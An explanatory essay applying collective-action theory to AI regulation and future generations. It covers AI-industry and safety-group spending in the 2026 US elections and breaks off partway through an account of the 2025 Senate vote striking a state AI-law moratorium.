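# Why humanity and its future generations are harder to represent in government decisions on AI than armies and industries

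## Why small groups organize and humanity does not

Governments are now deciding what artificial intelligence (AI) companies must test before they release a system, who pays when a system does harm, and how far soldiers may leave the choice of a target to a machine. Nearly everyone alive has some stake in these decisions, and so do future people, meaning people not yet born when a government decides. Today's children differ from future people because, although they cannot vote, their parents can, and some children join protest marches.

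The organizations that press governments hardest on AI represent only a small part of humanity. An AI company belongs to a narrow interest group, which is a small set of actors that each have a large stake in the same decision, such as the firms in one industry or a country's armed forces. Safety from badly built AI is a diffuse interest, which very many people share but each has only a small stake in. Economists and political scientists have argued since the 1960s that narrow groups often win against diffuse interests, even when the diffuse interest is worth more in total.

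*Regulating AI* (Callander, 2025) applies that argument to AI. Politicians can ignore voters who have not heard of an issue or won't decide their vote on it, but they will listen to anyone who can deliver votes by donating, organizing or winning public sympathy. Callander describes regulating a new technology as a race, because officials learn what harm it does only as the industry spreads it, and by then the industry may be strong enough to stop them from regulating it. As a warning, he cites the crypto industry, which he describes as the largest political contributor of the 2024 US elections. His argument is theoretical, with little evidence about AI companies themselves.

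What needs explaining is why numbers do not settle the matter, since politicians want votes and diffuse interests have most of them.

### Collective goods and free-riding

In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Olson (1965) argued that sharing an interest does not imply that people will organize to pursue it. Many political scientists of his day had assumed that groups pursue their shared interests much as individuals pursue their own. But groups usually want collective goods, which benefit every member whether or not they contributed. Each member therefore does best by free-riding, or leaving others to contribute. If everyone reasons this way, nobody contributes and the good is never provided. Later writers either build on this explanation or attack it.

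A collective good for one group may not benefit the public. A tariff is a collective good for the industry it protects, and removing it is a collective good for that industry's customers. Likewise, a weak AI rule is a collective good for the firms that a stronger rule would have bound.

Olson also assumed that everyone in the group agrees on the aim and how to reach it, and he still found that the group would have difficulty organizing. Disagreement makes this harder. He gave the example of the state. Despite the force of patriotism, no major state in modern history has supported itself on voluntary contributions, and all of them tax. A poll in which most people favour strict AI rules is therefore weak evidence that anyone will organize to get them.

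His condition for when a member will act alone is short. Let *V* be the gain to the whole group if it gets the collective good, *C* the cost of getting it, and *F* one member's share of the gain. The member will pay the entire cost herself if

*F* > *C*/*V*

Multiplying both sides by *V* gives the plain version: she pays if her own gain is larger than the whole bill.

### Ten firms against 300 million citizens

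Suppose a proposed safety rule would cost ten AI firms $100 million each and give 300 million citizens $10 each. A campaign for or against it costs $50 million, and for simplicity, a side that campaigns unopposed gets its way. The last column adds a billion future people who would also gain $10 each.

| | Ten AI firms | 300 million citizens | Citizens and a billion later people |
|---|---|---|---|
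| One member's gain from winning | $100 million | $10 | $10 |
| The group's gain (*V*) | $1 billion | $3 billion | $13 billion |
| One member's share (*F*) | 1 in 10 | 1 in 300 million | 1 in 1.3 billion |
| Campaign cost over group gain (*C*/*V*) | 1 in 20 | 1 in 60 | 1 in 260 |
| Would one member pay for it all? | Yes | No | No |

If a rule would cost each firm $100 million and gain each citizen $10, any one firm would spend $50 million to block it, but no citizen would spend that much to get it passed. The rule therefore fails, even though its total benefits are three times its total costs.

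Seventeen cents from each of the 300 million citizens would fund the campaign for the rule, but each keeps the money because the campaign will succeed or fail without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* explains that some part of a large group would often come out ahead even if only its own members paid. Here, 50 million citizens could give a dollar each and still gain $9 each. But each of them has the same reason to keep the dollar.

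The billion later people add $10 billion to the total stake but nothing to the budget. Including them shrinks both fractions in the table by the same proportion, because *V* is the denominator of both, so the answer doesn't change. The condition depends only on what some single member stands to gain and can pay, not on the total stake, which is uncomfortable for anyone who cares about humanity's long future.

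The result in this example depends on the number and size of the firms. With twenty equal firms, each would stand to lose $50 million and would just break even by funding a campaign alone. With forty, none would pay alone. If the firms are unequal, a giant with a third of the industry will pay even if there are a hundred small firms beside it. Olson called a group "privileged" if at least one member would pay for everything, and "latent" if it is so large that nobody notices whether any given member helps. Between them he put intermediate groups, which may or may not organize. In these groups, such as the forty firms, no member would pay alone, but each would notice if another dropped out.

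Even the ten firms could fail to fund the campaign. A firm that pays for it gains $50 million, while a firm that waits for another to pay gains $100 million. Game theorists call this a volunteer's dilemma. If the firms could not talk, and each paid or waited at random with odds that left the others indifferent between the two, each would pay about 7 percent of the time, and in 46 percent of cases nobody would pay. Olson noted this possibility in a footnote but doubted that firms would keep making the mistake for long. They can also meet and agree to pay $5 million each, and arranging such agreements is much of the purpose of a trade association.

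Even a small group of firms will probably lobby less than would be best for the group. A firm that gets a tenth of the benefit stops spending once another dollar of lobbying saves the industry less than ten dollars, because its own share is then less than the dollar it spent. Large groups fall much further short. Their members also have to find each other, bargain and run an office before any lobbying starts, and the cost of this is negligible for ten firms but not for a large group.

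Armed forces do not need to organize themselves, because the state has already organized them for another purpose and pays for them out of taxes. Free-riding therefore does not stop them from acting together. Where decisions require consensus, as in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, one government can also block a decision without allies.

### How large groups do organize

Large groups do exist, and some are powerful. Olson explains this partly by selective incentives, which are rewards that only contributors get or penalties that only non-contributors suffer. American farm organizations were his best case. The Farmers Union sponsored insurance companies that normally dealt only with members or people about to join, and farm cooperatives allied with it deducted union dues from the money they owed farmers. Farmers joined for the insurance and the cooperative, and the lobbying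 was a by-product. A rival body, the National Farmers Organization, tried to do without such incentives, and its attempts to hold crops off the market failed. Olson added that if it ever succeeded without them, and without violence, that would count against his theory.

Selective incentives such as insurance cannot reach future people, but they can reach living people who care about the future. Club membership, a salary or the respect of colleagues may hold together an organization that represents people who will never join it. The organization's goals, however, then depend on its living members and why they joined.

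Another answer is that a patron, such as a rich donor, firm, foundation or state, pays to organize a group that could not organize itself. Walker (1983) surveyed 913 interest groups listed in a Washington directory and got usable replies from 564. He found that the founding and survival of groups depended more on outside money than on attracting and keeping members. *Public Interest Group Entrepreneurship and Theories of Group Mobilization*, a later survey of founders of public interest groups, contradicts the strong version of this claim. Many of the groups began at a patron's request, but most began because an independent founder set out to start one.

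The two findings conflict less than they seem to. A founder may start a group without a patron and need one two years later. Founders may also remember their own part more vividly than the foundation's, and both surveys missed the groups that never got started. *Resources and Agendas*, which later discussed Walker's work, reads it as showing that citizens' groups rely on donors and foundations more than other groups do. That fits the example above, where seventeen cents is not worth collecting.

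Patrons are also the only funders whose decision can depend on the number of future people. Suppose a donor wants nothing for herself but values a dollar for a stranger at some fraction of a dollar of her own. For the 300 million citizens alone, she would fund the $50 million campaign if that fraction were above 1.7 cents. Counting the later billion people equally lowers the threshold to about 0.4 cents. Olson noticed the extreme case, in which a movement expects benefits so large that even a tiny share of them, or a tiny increase in their probability, would justify one person's sacrifice. He doubted that this was the best way to understand such movements, and conceded that his theory was not sufficient for philanthropic lobbies, which speak for people other than their supporters, as any lobby for future people must. His theory explains why future people will not fund such a lobby, but it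 is a poor guide to whether a billionaire will.

The remaining way for a diffuse interest to gain representation is through a political entrepreneur, someone who builds a campaign for it and is rewarded with votes, office or reputation. The political scientist James Q. Wilson worked out when to expect one. According to Contemporary Thinkers' page on his 1980 book *The Politics of Regulation*, he first explored the idea in the last chapter of *Political Organizations* and developed it in the 1980 book, after sending students to study how regulatory agencies behaved. He sorted policies by who gets the benefits and who bears the burdens. The examples below come from a Stanford GSB teaching slide, *Wilson/Lowi typology and examples* (2001).

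| | Costs fall on a few | Costs spread over many |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits go to a few** | Interest group politics (telecommunications) | Client politics (rivers and harbours) |
| **Benefits spread over many** | Entrepreneurial politics (closing loopholes) | Majoritarian politics (welfare increases) |

The AI safety rule in the example falls under what Wilson called entrepreneurial politics, because many people each gain a little while ten firms pay. Such rules do pass, but Wilson thought they needed someone skilled enough to use a scandal or disaster, put opponents on the defensive and tie the proposal to a widely shared value. Ralph Nader's campaign for safer cars in the 1960s is the usual example.

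Gustavsson (1980), in *Types of Policy and Types of Politics*, pointed out that Wilson was classifying changes of policy by how each change affects costs and benefits. A proposal to adopt the AI rule is therefore entrepreneurial politics, but a proposal to repeal it next year is client politics, because a few would gain and many would each lose a little. *The Political Analyst's Toolkit*, a university teaching module, lists speed and stealth among the tactics for client politics and delay among those for entrepreneurial politics. If that is right, supporters of AI rules have to win in public and then keep watching for quiet attempts at repeal.

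The table is more a way to sort cases than a tested law. In *Models of Regulation*, a review of the 1980 book, DeLong noted that its nine case studies came from nine different authors and that Wilson himself admitted he had no rule for choosing the agencies. The table also doesn't account for when costs and benefits occur. A rule that makes AI products slightly more expensive for everyone now and benefits only people born after 2100 would count as majoritarian politics, because many people pay and many gain, but only those who pay are represented in the legislature.

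### What is different about future people

Consumers and taxpayers are badly organized too, and Olson ended his book with these "forgotten groups", who suffer in silence. They can still vote, however, and in a 1971 appendix he accepted the economist Richard Wagner's point that politicians looking for votes may offer something even to people with no lobby. Voting takes so little effort that many people do it without considering the effort.

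The Brundtland report, a 1987 United Nations commission report on sustainable development, observed that future people "have no political or financial power" and "cannot challenge our decisions" (quoted in Düvel and Schmidt, 2026). They also cannot return a favour. Two groups alive at the same time can trade support, or at least threaten each other, but a government that protects people in the year 2200 gets nothing from them. Düvel and Schmidt argue that future people's basic rights still bind the living, but only where a feasible and proportionate way to protect them exists. Their argument concerns what governments owe future people, and it does not give anyone an incentive to meet that obligation.

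Many democratic theorists think the gap is a fault in the system. They usually appeal to the all-affected principle, under which a political decision should take account of the interests of everyone it significantly affects. Setälä (2024), in *The Politics of Non‐Existence*, applies the principle to future people and acknowledges its difficulties. The principle is about justice, whereas democracy means that a people governs itself, and the two can require different things. Who counts as affected also depends on the policy, since an energy law and a pension reform may affect quite different future people. For AI the range seems wider still, from customers a decade away to everyone who would ever have lived.

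Even a government that accepts the principle has to find out what future people want. *Three Challenges for Long-Term Decision-Making in Democracies* (2025) separates this problem of knowledge from the problem of incentives. Setälä similarly distinguishes misrepresentation, which is getting future people's interests wrong through ignorance, bias or self-interest, from negligence, which is knowing those interests well enough but giving way to a lobby or today's majority. Better forecasts and wider discussion help with misrepresentation, but she expects them to help less with negligence.

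A proxy is a living person, body or machine that speaks for people who cannot speak for themselves. If a proxy misrepresents future people, this is hard to catch because they cannot contradict it. Members of a trade union, by contrast, can say when it misstates what they want and elect someone else. Living people can check only the proxy's reasoning and evidence, and proposals for proxies differ largely in who does this checking.

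Policies can also change which people will exist in the future, which creates what the philosopher Derek Parfit, in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), called the non-identity problem. Each person grows from one particular egg and sperm, so if her parents had conceived a month later, a different child would have been born. Big policies change who meets whom and when, and after a century or two the people alive under one policy may all be different from those who would have lived under another. Parfit asked how many of his readers could claim that they would exist if nobody had invented railways and motor cars. Suppose a government chooses lax AI rules and people in 2200 live badly as a result. They cannot complain that the rules made them worse off, because under strict rules they would never have lived. Similarly, the billion later people in the example who gain $10 each are two different billions,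 one under each policy. Parfit did not conclude that the choice is harmless. He held that if the same number of people will live either way, the outcome in which people live worse is the worse outcome, even if they are different people. This answer is harder to apply to existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects, because the numbers then differ and extinction leaves no later people to compare. A proxy can still represent future people, but it has to defend whoever comes to exist rather than particular clients.

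### Do large groups really lose?

Some of Olson's followers claimed more than the evidence supported. The economist George Stigler wrote in 1971 that regulation "as a rule" benefits the industry it regulates. Coglianese, who rates Stigler's article highly, says that this exaggerates the power of business and that Stigler's data did not rule out the rival explanation that regulators were serving the public. Olson's own evidence is also thin in places. He cites a study of a bank in which the subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members and the others averaged 14. Managers choose the size of their committees, so the study is weak evidence about an industry facing the public.

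The most technical objection concerns the group size paradox, the prediction that a larger group will be less effective than a smaller one. Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray's *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (2001) models two or more groups fighting over a prize, with each group's chance of winning equal to its share of the total effort. In this model, whether the paradox holds depends on how quickly the burden of effort grows. If the burden on a person rises with the square of her effort, or faster, larger groups do better, even if members must divide the whole prize among themselves. If the burden rises more slowly, larger groups still do better when enough of the prize is a collective good that sharing does not use up. Larger groups have this advantage because a person's first minute of effort is almost no burden, and they can spread the work across more people.

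Their model reverses the result of the worked example. If the burden of effort rises with the square of the effort for firms and citizens alike, the citizens' $3 billion stake against the firms' $1 billion leads them to put in about 1.7 times as much effort and win 63 percent of the time. This is plausible where letters and votes decide the matter, but much less so where money does, because a firm can hire a second lobbyist for about the price of the first, whereas a citizen finds a fifth evening of phone calls harder than the first.

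None of this helps future people directly. In the same model, the chance of winning would rise from 63 to 78 percent if the later billion could act, but they have no first minutes to give.

Gary Becker's *A Theory of Competition among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983) raises a different objection. Pressure groups compete, so a group's influence depends on how well it controls free-riding compared with its opponents. Favours to one group usually cost the losers more than the winners gain, and as that waste grows, the losers have more reason to resist. Very wasteful favours should therefore be hard to keep. In the example, blocking the rule costs living citizens $3 billion and saves firms $1 billion. That $2 billion waste should provoke some resistance. Counting the losses of later people raises the waste to $12 billion but adds no resistance, because resistance comes only from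 living people who feel the loss.

A living public can protect future people by accident, though, when it wins a rule for its own sake that also benefits them. Future people are then the free-riders. How often this happens in AI policy is probably the most important open question for the argument as a whole. A rule against systems that could cause a catastrophe next year would benefit many people alive today. But a rule that burdens today's citizens and brings benefits only after their deaths creates what Setälä calls an intergenerational conflict, and in that case the work of Becker and of Esteban and Ray gives little reason for optimism.

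Gunnar Trumbull makes the most useful objection to Olson. In *Strength in Numbers* (2012), he compared consumer, credit, farm and pharmaceutical policy across several countries and found that diffuse interests won quite often. He argues that Olson mistook the main obstacle, which is legitimacy more than organization. An industry that asks for something only for itself looks bad, so it needs to show that the public gains too. Activists, officials and sometimes firms then form a coalition around a story about the public good, and the diffuse interest gets its policy even though its millions of members never organized. Because his cases are a selection, they show that such wins happen but not how common they are. The consumers he studied could also vote and shop elsewhere, which future generations cannot do.

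Future people could still have legitimacy, because legitimacy does not require members. Climate politics offers some evidence for this. Setälä notes that campaigners have sued governments over the rights of future generations, and that young people have successfully mobilized to hold governments to account. The young campaigners were also defending their own later lives, so this is another case in which present and future interests overlap. Anyone can also appeal to the public good. An AI company can claim that future people will need the medicines that fast development brings, while a campaigner can claim that they will need slow development to live at all. Both may be sincere, but a legislature has to judge their claims on the available evidence about the future, because the people who could confirm either one do not yet exist.

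## AI companies' money in the 2026 US elections

In the example of the ten firms, a campaign cost $50 million and any one firm would have paid for it alone. Something close to that happened in the United States in August 2025, when a few technology investors and executives set up a super PAC called Leading the Future. A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates or coordinate that spending with them. By the end of the year, Leading the Future's main committee had raised $50.3 million. According to NOTUS, a Washington news site, $50 million of that came from four people who gave $12.5 million each: Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI; his wife Anna; and Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

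Leading the Future announced $125 million for 2025. Fox News' *AI power players pour cash into competitive primaries* (2026) described that figure as commitments to the super PAC and associated organizations, so it can include unpaid promises and money held by the network's non-profit arm, Build American AI, which need not name its donors. The super PAC and its affiliates reported only $50.8 million to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), which keeps the public record of campaign money, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry’s $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). One arm of the network, Think Big, spends on Democrats and another, American Mission, spends on Republicans, so that the donors will have allies in Congress whichever party wins.

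The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) reported $25 million from the Brockmans and $100 million linked to Andreessen Horowitz by June 2026. The firm has billions of dollars in AI companies, so it can easily meet Olson's condition for paying alone, which is that its own gain exceeds the full cost. If its holdings were worth an assumed $10 billion, a campaign that raised their value by more than 1 percent would more than repay the $100 million.

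Most of the industry gave Leading the Future little or nothing, although weaker rules would benefit other companies too. Perplexity, an AI search company, gave $100,000. Amazon, Alphabet and Microsoft have their own committees that give to both parties, and Meta announced $65 million for super PACs that work on state contests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*. Some of this is probably free-riding. But the four large donors may not have been calculating a return, since a billionaire who believed in fast AI would give just as much.

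The donors copied their method from Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC. In 2024 Fairshake and its affiliates spent $133 million on congressional races and backed the winner in 52 of the 61 where they spent at least $100,000. Their ads focused on the issues voters cared about, which seldom included crypto. Fairshake spent $40 million helping to unseat Sherrod Brown, the crypto sceptic who led the Senate Banking Committee. Members who keep their seats also take a defeat like that as a warning. Doug Calidas, who works for a group that wants tougher AI rules, told the Los Angeles Times that members of both parties "are scared they're going to replicate that model".

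Copying the crypto industry's approach posed a problem for AI companies. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, pointed out that few Americans own crypto, whereas anger about AI was already growing in both parties.

### The campaign against Alex Bores

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, a member of New York's state assembly, as its first target in November 2025. Bores had written the RAISE Act, which requires AI companies to report safety incidents and publish information about their safeguards. He was running in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat so Democratic that the primary would probably decide the election. Weigel reported that Bores had not been near the front of a crowded field before the super PAC targeted him.

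NEPM's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) quotes an early ad arguing that laws like Bores's would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". This was the donors' main policy complaint. They wanted one national framework that would include pre-emption, in which national law overrides state law. Other messages attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data company with contracts from the immigration agency ICE. He replied that he had left because of those contracts, and that Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was a donor to Leading the Future.

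On 23 June 2026 Bores lost to Micah Lasher by 35 percent to 39. Think Big, funded by a few rich people whom Bores had regulated as a legislator, had spent about $8.3 million against him. Public First, a rival network that favours stricter rules, had spent about $15 million for him. Lasher had the support of the governor, the retiring congressman and the former mayor Michael Bloomberg, and HR NEWS (2026), a newsletter, reported that a super PAC backed by Bloomberg had spent $10 million for him. Think Big and that super PAC together spent about $18 million, not much more than Public First. With such similar funding and a margin of four points, nobody can say whether Think Big's money decided the race.

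It is also unclear what the industry won. Lasher supports a moratorium on data centres and Bores did not, as an article posted by the advocacy group Encode AI pointed out. Leading the Future's election-night statement didn't mention Bores by name.

Leading the Future did lose a donor over the race. OpenAI's employees objected so strongly afterwards that Brockman backed out of a further $25 million donation, according to *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, Bloomberg's report on the elections as carried by NDTV Profit. That is nearly as much as the network spent on all its primaries. Ron Conway, its only named Democratic funder, said through a spokesperson in October that he would not give again. Olson's theory barely accounts for this kind of pressure. OpenAI's researchers could influence Brockman without outspending him because he needs them to keep working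 for the company.

### The results of 3 November 2026

Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Leading the Future spent the most in the general election on Darline Graham, a Republican senator in South Carolina, who lost in a state that Donald Trump had carried by 18 points. Aaron Flint in Montana and Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina, two Republicans on whom American Mission had spent more than $500,000, also lost. Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat whom Think Big had supported in his primary, kept a highly competitive seat.

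Leading the Future backed 48 congressional candidates, and 41 of them won. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* relayed WIRED's explanation that most of the network's money had gone to candidates who were already expected to win, while most of its candidates in close races lost.

Estimates of the network's spending vary by source. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, analysed FEC records for the Intercept a week before the vote, and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarized the details. UA.News reported CNBC's count in *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections* and TechCrunch's in *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

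| Count | Leading the Future's network | Groups for stricter rules |
|---|---|---|
| CNBC, to 20 October, via UA.News | about $26 million on primaries, $8 million on general elections | $32.1 million on primaries, $6.9 million on general elections |
| The Intercept, to 26 October, via Bot Mutiny | $7.4 million on general elections | $1.1 million on general elections (Public First only) |
| TechCrunch, after the vote, via UA.News | $27.4 million on primaries | no total |
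| Bloomberg, after the vote, via NDTV Profit | at least $54 million in all | more than $63 million in all (Public First's own figure) |

The Intercept counted only Public First on the stricter side, and CNBC probably counted more committees. Bloomberg's totals may include spending outside congressional races, such as the $2 million that Leading the Future spent on ads for Byron Donalds, the winning candidate for governor of Florida.

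Most of the money went to primaries by every count. Sledge found that only 5 percent of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general elections. That share rose in the last days. The Intercept's figures imply that Leading the Future had spent about $2.3 million in competitive races by 26 October, but Bloomberg's final figure for Graham alone is $4.1 million. TechCrunch's figure is $4.8 million because it includes Building the Future, a closely linked committee.

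The industry may have pulled back for two reasons. Outside observers told Sledge that it had discovered how much voters disliked it, and Leading the Future said that money has more effect in primaries, where it can make a candidate's name known and shape the candidate's views on AI.

The most dramatic totals combine AI and crypto spending. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the two industries' super PACs had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called, with $74.7 million spent on the losing side and $28.3 million on the winning side. The crypto super PAC Fairshake alone spent $166 million in the elections, so this result is mainly about crypto. Sherrod Brown was among the winners, returning to the Senate two years after Fairshake helped to remove him.

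The filings also have a gap. American Mission and Think Big paid $17.4 million and $21.3 million to two Delaware companies for work ranging from ad production to consulting. The Campaign Legal Center, a watchdog, complained in May that this hides who did the work. Leading the Future has defended its methods as legal. The FEC did not have enough members to act on the complaint.

### What voters were angry about

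In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Exit polls found that 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reported that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters but not the most important issue. Most Republicans did not want a data centre nearby, but most of them still voted Republican.

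In Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms*, researchers drew on their August survey of 1,000 adults. People who opposed data centres were more likely to plan to vote Democratic, even after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics. This is a correlation between two answers in one survey, and the researchers wrote only that the industry's unpopularity may have hurt Republicans. The national swing, which was large enough to flip South Carolina, also had other causes.

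These results are an awkward example of a large, diffuse public beating a narrow interest group, because each neighbour of a data centre has a fairly large stake and knows where the building will be. Neighbours live with the noise and may pay more for water and electricity. When the researchers asked opponents for their reasons, 28 percent mentioned the environment, 15 percent their quality of life, 13 percent distrust of AI or its makers, and 10 percent utility bills. Voters approved limits on data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, which may give future people some cleaner water. The limits may not make AI safer, since a company that cannot build in Ohio can train the same system in another state.

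### Public First and Guardrails Alliance

Former congressmen Brad Carson, a Democrat, and Chris Stewart, a Republican, founded Public First in response to Leading the Future, a rival super PAC that Carson described to the Los Angeles Times as "the forcing function". Becker's model, in which pressure from one group provokes resistance from the group that stands to lose, predicts something like this, but here much of the resistance came from inside the industry. Public First's non-profit, Public First Action, had raised $80 million by the time Scripps News looked at its finances, half of it from Anthropic, the AI company that former OpenAI employees founded. Millions more came from donors whose names are not public.

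Anthropic stipulated that its money could not be spent on elections. This condition limits election spending less than it seems to, because when Anthropic's gift pays for salaries and research, the recipient can spend other donors' money on ads.

Ten of the 17 congressional candidates that Public First backed won, including Manny Rutinel of Colorado and Scott Wiener of California, who had each written one of the country's broadest state AI laws. The Republicans it backed did worse. In Moskowitz's Florida district, Public First's Republican arm spent nearly $857,000 supporting his opponent, Scott Singer, and another $740,000 against one of Singer's rivals for the nomination. Think Big spent $310,000 supporting Moskowitz, who won.

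The side that claimed to speak for the public spent more than the side that spoke for the industry, which one would not expect from a simple reading of Olson. This happened because the industry had split, and one part of it funded the side that claimed to speak for the public. OpenAI and Anthropic compete for customers and staff, and both were preparing to sell shares to the public while their allies fought over regulation.

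A Gallup poll from September 2025 is Carson's best evidence that a diffuse interest can still belong to the public when a company pays for it. *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads* (Gold, 2025) reported that 80 percent of US adults in the poll wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Public First's programme fits that view: more disclosure by the leading AI companies, controls on exports of advanced chips, and no pre-emption of state laws.

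But that programme leaves out some things voters want. In a CNBC survey, 52 percent said companies should pause the development of advanced AI until Congress passes relevant rules, and 32 percent said they should continue. A pause would stop Anthropic's main business. A group that gets half its income from one company can leave out such a demand without being told to, because it will know what that company will accept. The public therefore has a well-funded advocate for the views it shares with Anthropic, but has to find another for the rest.

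Guardrails Alliance is a super PAC that started in June 2026 to oppose industry money, and technology workers are its main base. Curi (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates*, reported the group's first general-election ads, a $1.2 million campaign against three candidates whom Leading the Future had backed. Two of them, Flint and the California Democrat Jimmy Gomez, lost. The budget for those ads was about a fiftieth of what Public First spent in all. That is roughly what Olson would expect of a group without a large patron, though technology workers are well paid and easy to reach, so they are not a representative sample of the public. QuitGPT, a boycott campaign, tried the cheaper method of assembling more than 50 grassroots groups to ask candidates to refuse Leading the Future's money, as its *Bleeding the Future* page explains.

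### Bootleggers and Baptists

Free-market critics have a harsher account of companies that ask for rules. The economist Bruce Yandle called it "bootleggers and Baptists", after the laws that closed American liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers gained because they sold liquor while the shops were shut. R Street Institute, a think tank, applies the idea to AI, with safety advocates as the Baptists and established AI companies as the bootleggers. A company with a large legal department can afford to comply with a complicated law, but a new competitor may not be able to, so the law protects the company from competition at the public's expense.

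R Street concedes that many safety advocates are sincere, and its argument doesn't require any of them to be insincere. It also uses Olson's own theory. It argues that future companies go unrepresented because founders who have not yet entered the market are a latent group that cannot lobby, whereas the big companies have already organized.

The charge that safety rules mainly protect established companies describes a real mechanism, but it fits the 2026 campaign only partly. OpenAI is as established as Anthropic, so if the charge were right, its president had little reason to spend $25 million on the other side. Andreessen Horowitz fits better, since it invests in new companies that compliance costs would hurt. The bootleggers-and-Baptists theory also applies to Leading the Future, whose appeals to jobs, children's safety and competition with China could serve as the "Baptist", or moral,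 arguments for a light rule that suits its donors.

A donor's motive cannot show whether a law is good. The bootleggers' profits did not prove that the Baptists were wrong about drink. A better test is how the law affects small companies. A law that exempts them is a poor tool for keeping competitors out, and a legislator can check for an exemption without deciding who is sincere.

Leading the Future argues that its agenda benefits everyone. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) quotes its stated mission as opposing policies that "stifle innovation", let China take the lead or "make it harder to bring AI's benefits into the world". The same argument can be made for future people, but delay harms them less than it harms people alive today. If a rule delays a cancer drug by five years, some patients will die before it arrives, but someone born in 2100 will have the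 drug either way. A permanent catastrophe would still affect her. For future people, the case for speed depends more on compounding growth, or on the fear that whichever country leads in AI will set lasting terms. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat who was one of the network's main beneficiaries, acknowledged both the benefits and the risks: "AI could potentially cure cancer, but it could also destroy our kids."

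### What the money changed

By the summer, 25 of the 28 candidates backed by Leading the Future had won their primaries, according to an article posted by Rep. Ted Lieu's office. This is weak evidence of influence, because donors prefer likely winners. Al Olszewski lost a Republican primary in Montana by 30 points after a super PAC backed by Brockman spent $877,000 on ads for his opponent, and he blamed the money. Ads can matter in a primary where few voters know the candidates, but $877,000 in ads seems unlikely to account for a 30-point margin.

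The best evidence is for two effects that Leading the Future did not want. It made Bores better known and gave Carson his reason to start Public First.

Its influence on the winners is harder to see. Donalds backed state AI rules that the network's funders opposed, despite the $2 million in ads, and McAdams wants federal guardrails. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog, argues that the aim was to intimidate legislators into leaving AI safety alone. If that worked, the evidence would be bills that legislators never introduced, which FEC filings don't record.

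The network may not need many victories, because its opponents' bills have to pass both houses and avoid a veto, and blocking them at any one of these stages is enough. Most bills also need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, as Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, pointed out after the election. Democrats have 56 seats, and 41 senators can block an AI law. In September the network announced $2 million for Republican Senate candidates in Louisiana, Mississippi, South Carolina and South Dakota, where Republicans normally win. A donor trying to change who sat in the Senate would have spent the money elsewhere, but these states might well have been chosen to get a hearing from senators who could block a bill.

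## Attempts to block or delay AI rules in Washington and Brussels

Even if an industry can block AI bills in the Senate, states can still pass their own. State legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and enacted 131 of them, according to a count by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group, cited in Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). To stop such laws all at once, companies need Congress to pass a law that pre-empts them. Companies in Europe had a similar problem, because the EU's AI Act was already law and its next large set of duties would begin in August 2026 unless the EU changed the date. By December 2026, companies had failed to get pre-emption through Congress but had won a delay of a year or more in Europe.

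A theory from the political scientist Pepper Culpepper might explain the difference. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), he studied how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan made rules on hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against its managers' wishes. Few voters followed the subject, and managers usually got the rules they wanted. Politicians had no votes to gain by mastering the details, so they deferred to the managers' expertise and often left the drafting to committees that included business representatives. Culpepper argued that business loses much of this advantage when the public starts to care, as it did about executive pay, because politicians can then lose votes by siding with business. His theory adds to Olson's account of which groups will organize by explaining why a well-organized group can still lose.

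### Pre-emption from the budget bill to the FTC

In May 2025, Republicans in the House of Representatives put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into a budget bill that also contained much of President Trump's tax programme. The House passed the bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican who voted for it, said afterwards that she had not known the moratorium was in it.

Senator Ted Cruz of Texas championed the Senate version of the moratorium, which would have made states choose between federal broadband money and enforcing their AI laws. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, said this held $42 billion hostage. Her account, the committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, lists 17 Republican governors and 40 state attorneys general among the opponents, along with groups including the conservative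 Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress.

Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, then agreed with Cruz on a five-year version that exempted some laws on child safety and deepfakes, as Gross reported in *Senate votes 99-1 to remove AI moratorium from megabill* (2025). The deal soon collapsed, and Blackburn joined Cantwell in proposing to strike the whole provision. The Senate did so by 99 votes to 1 at about 4:30 a.m. on 1 July, according to *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium* (2025) by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigned against the moratorium.

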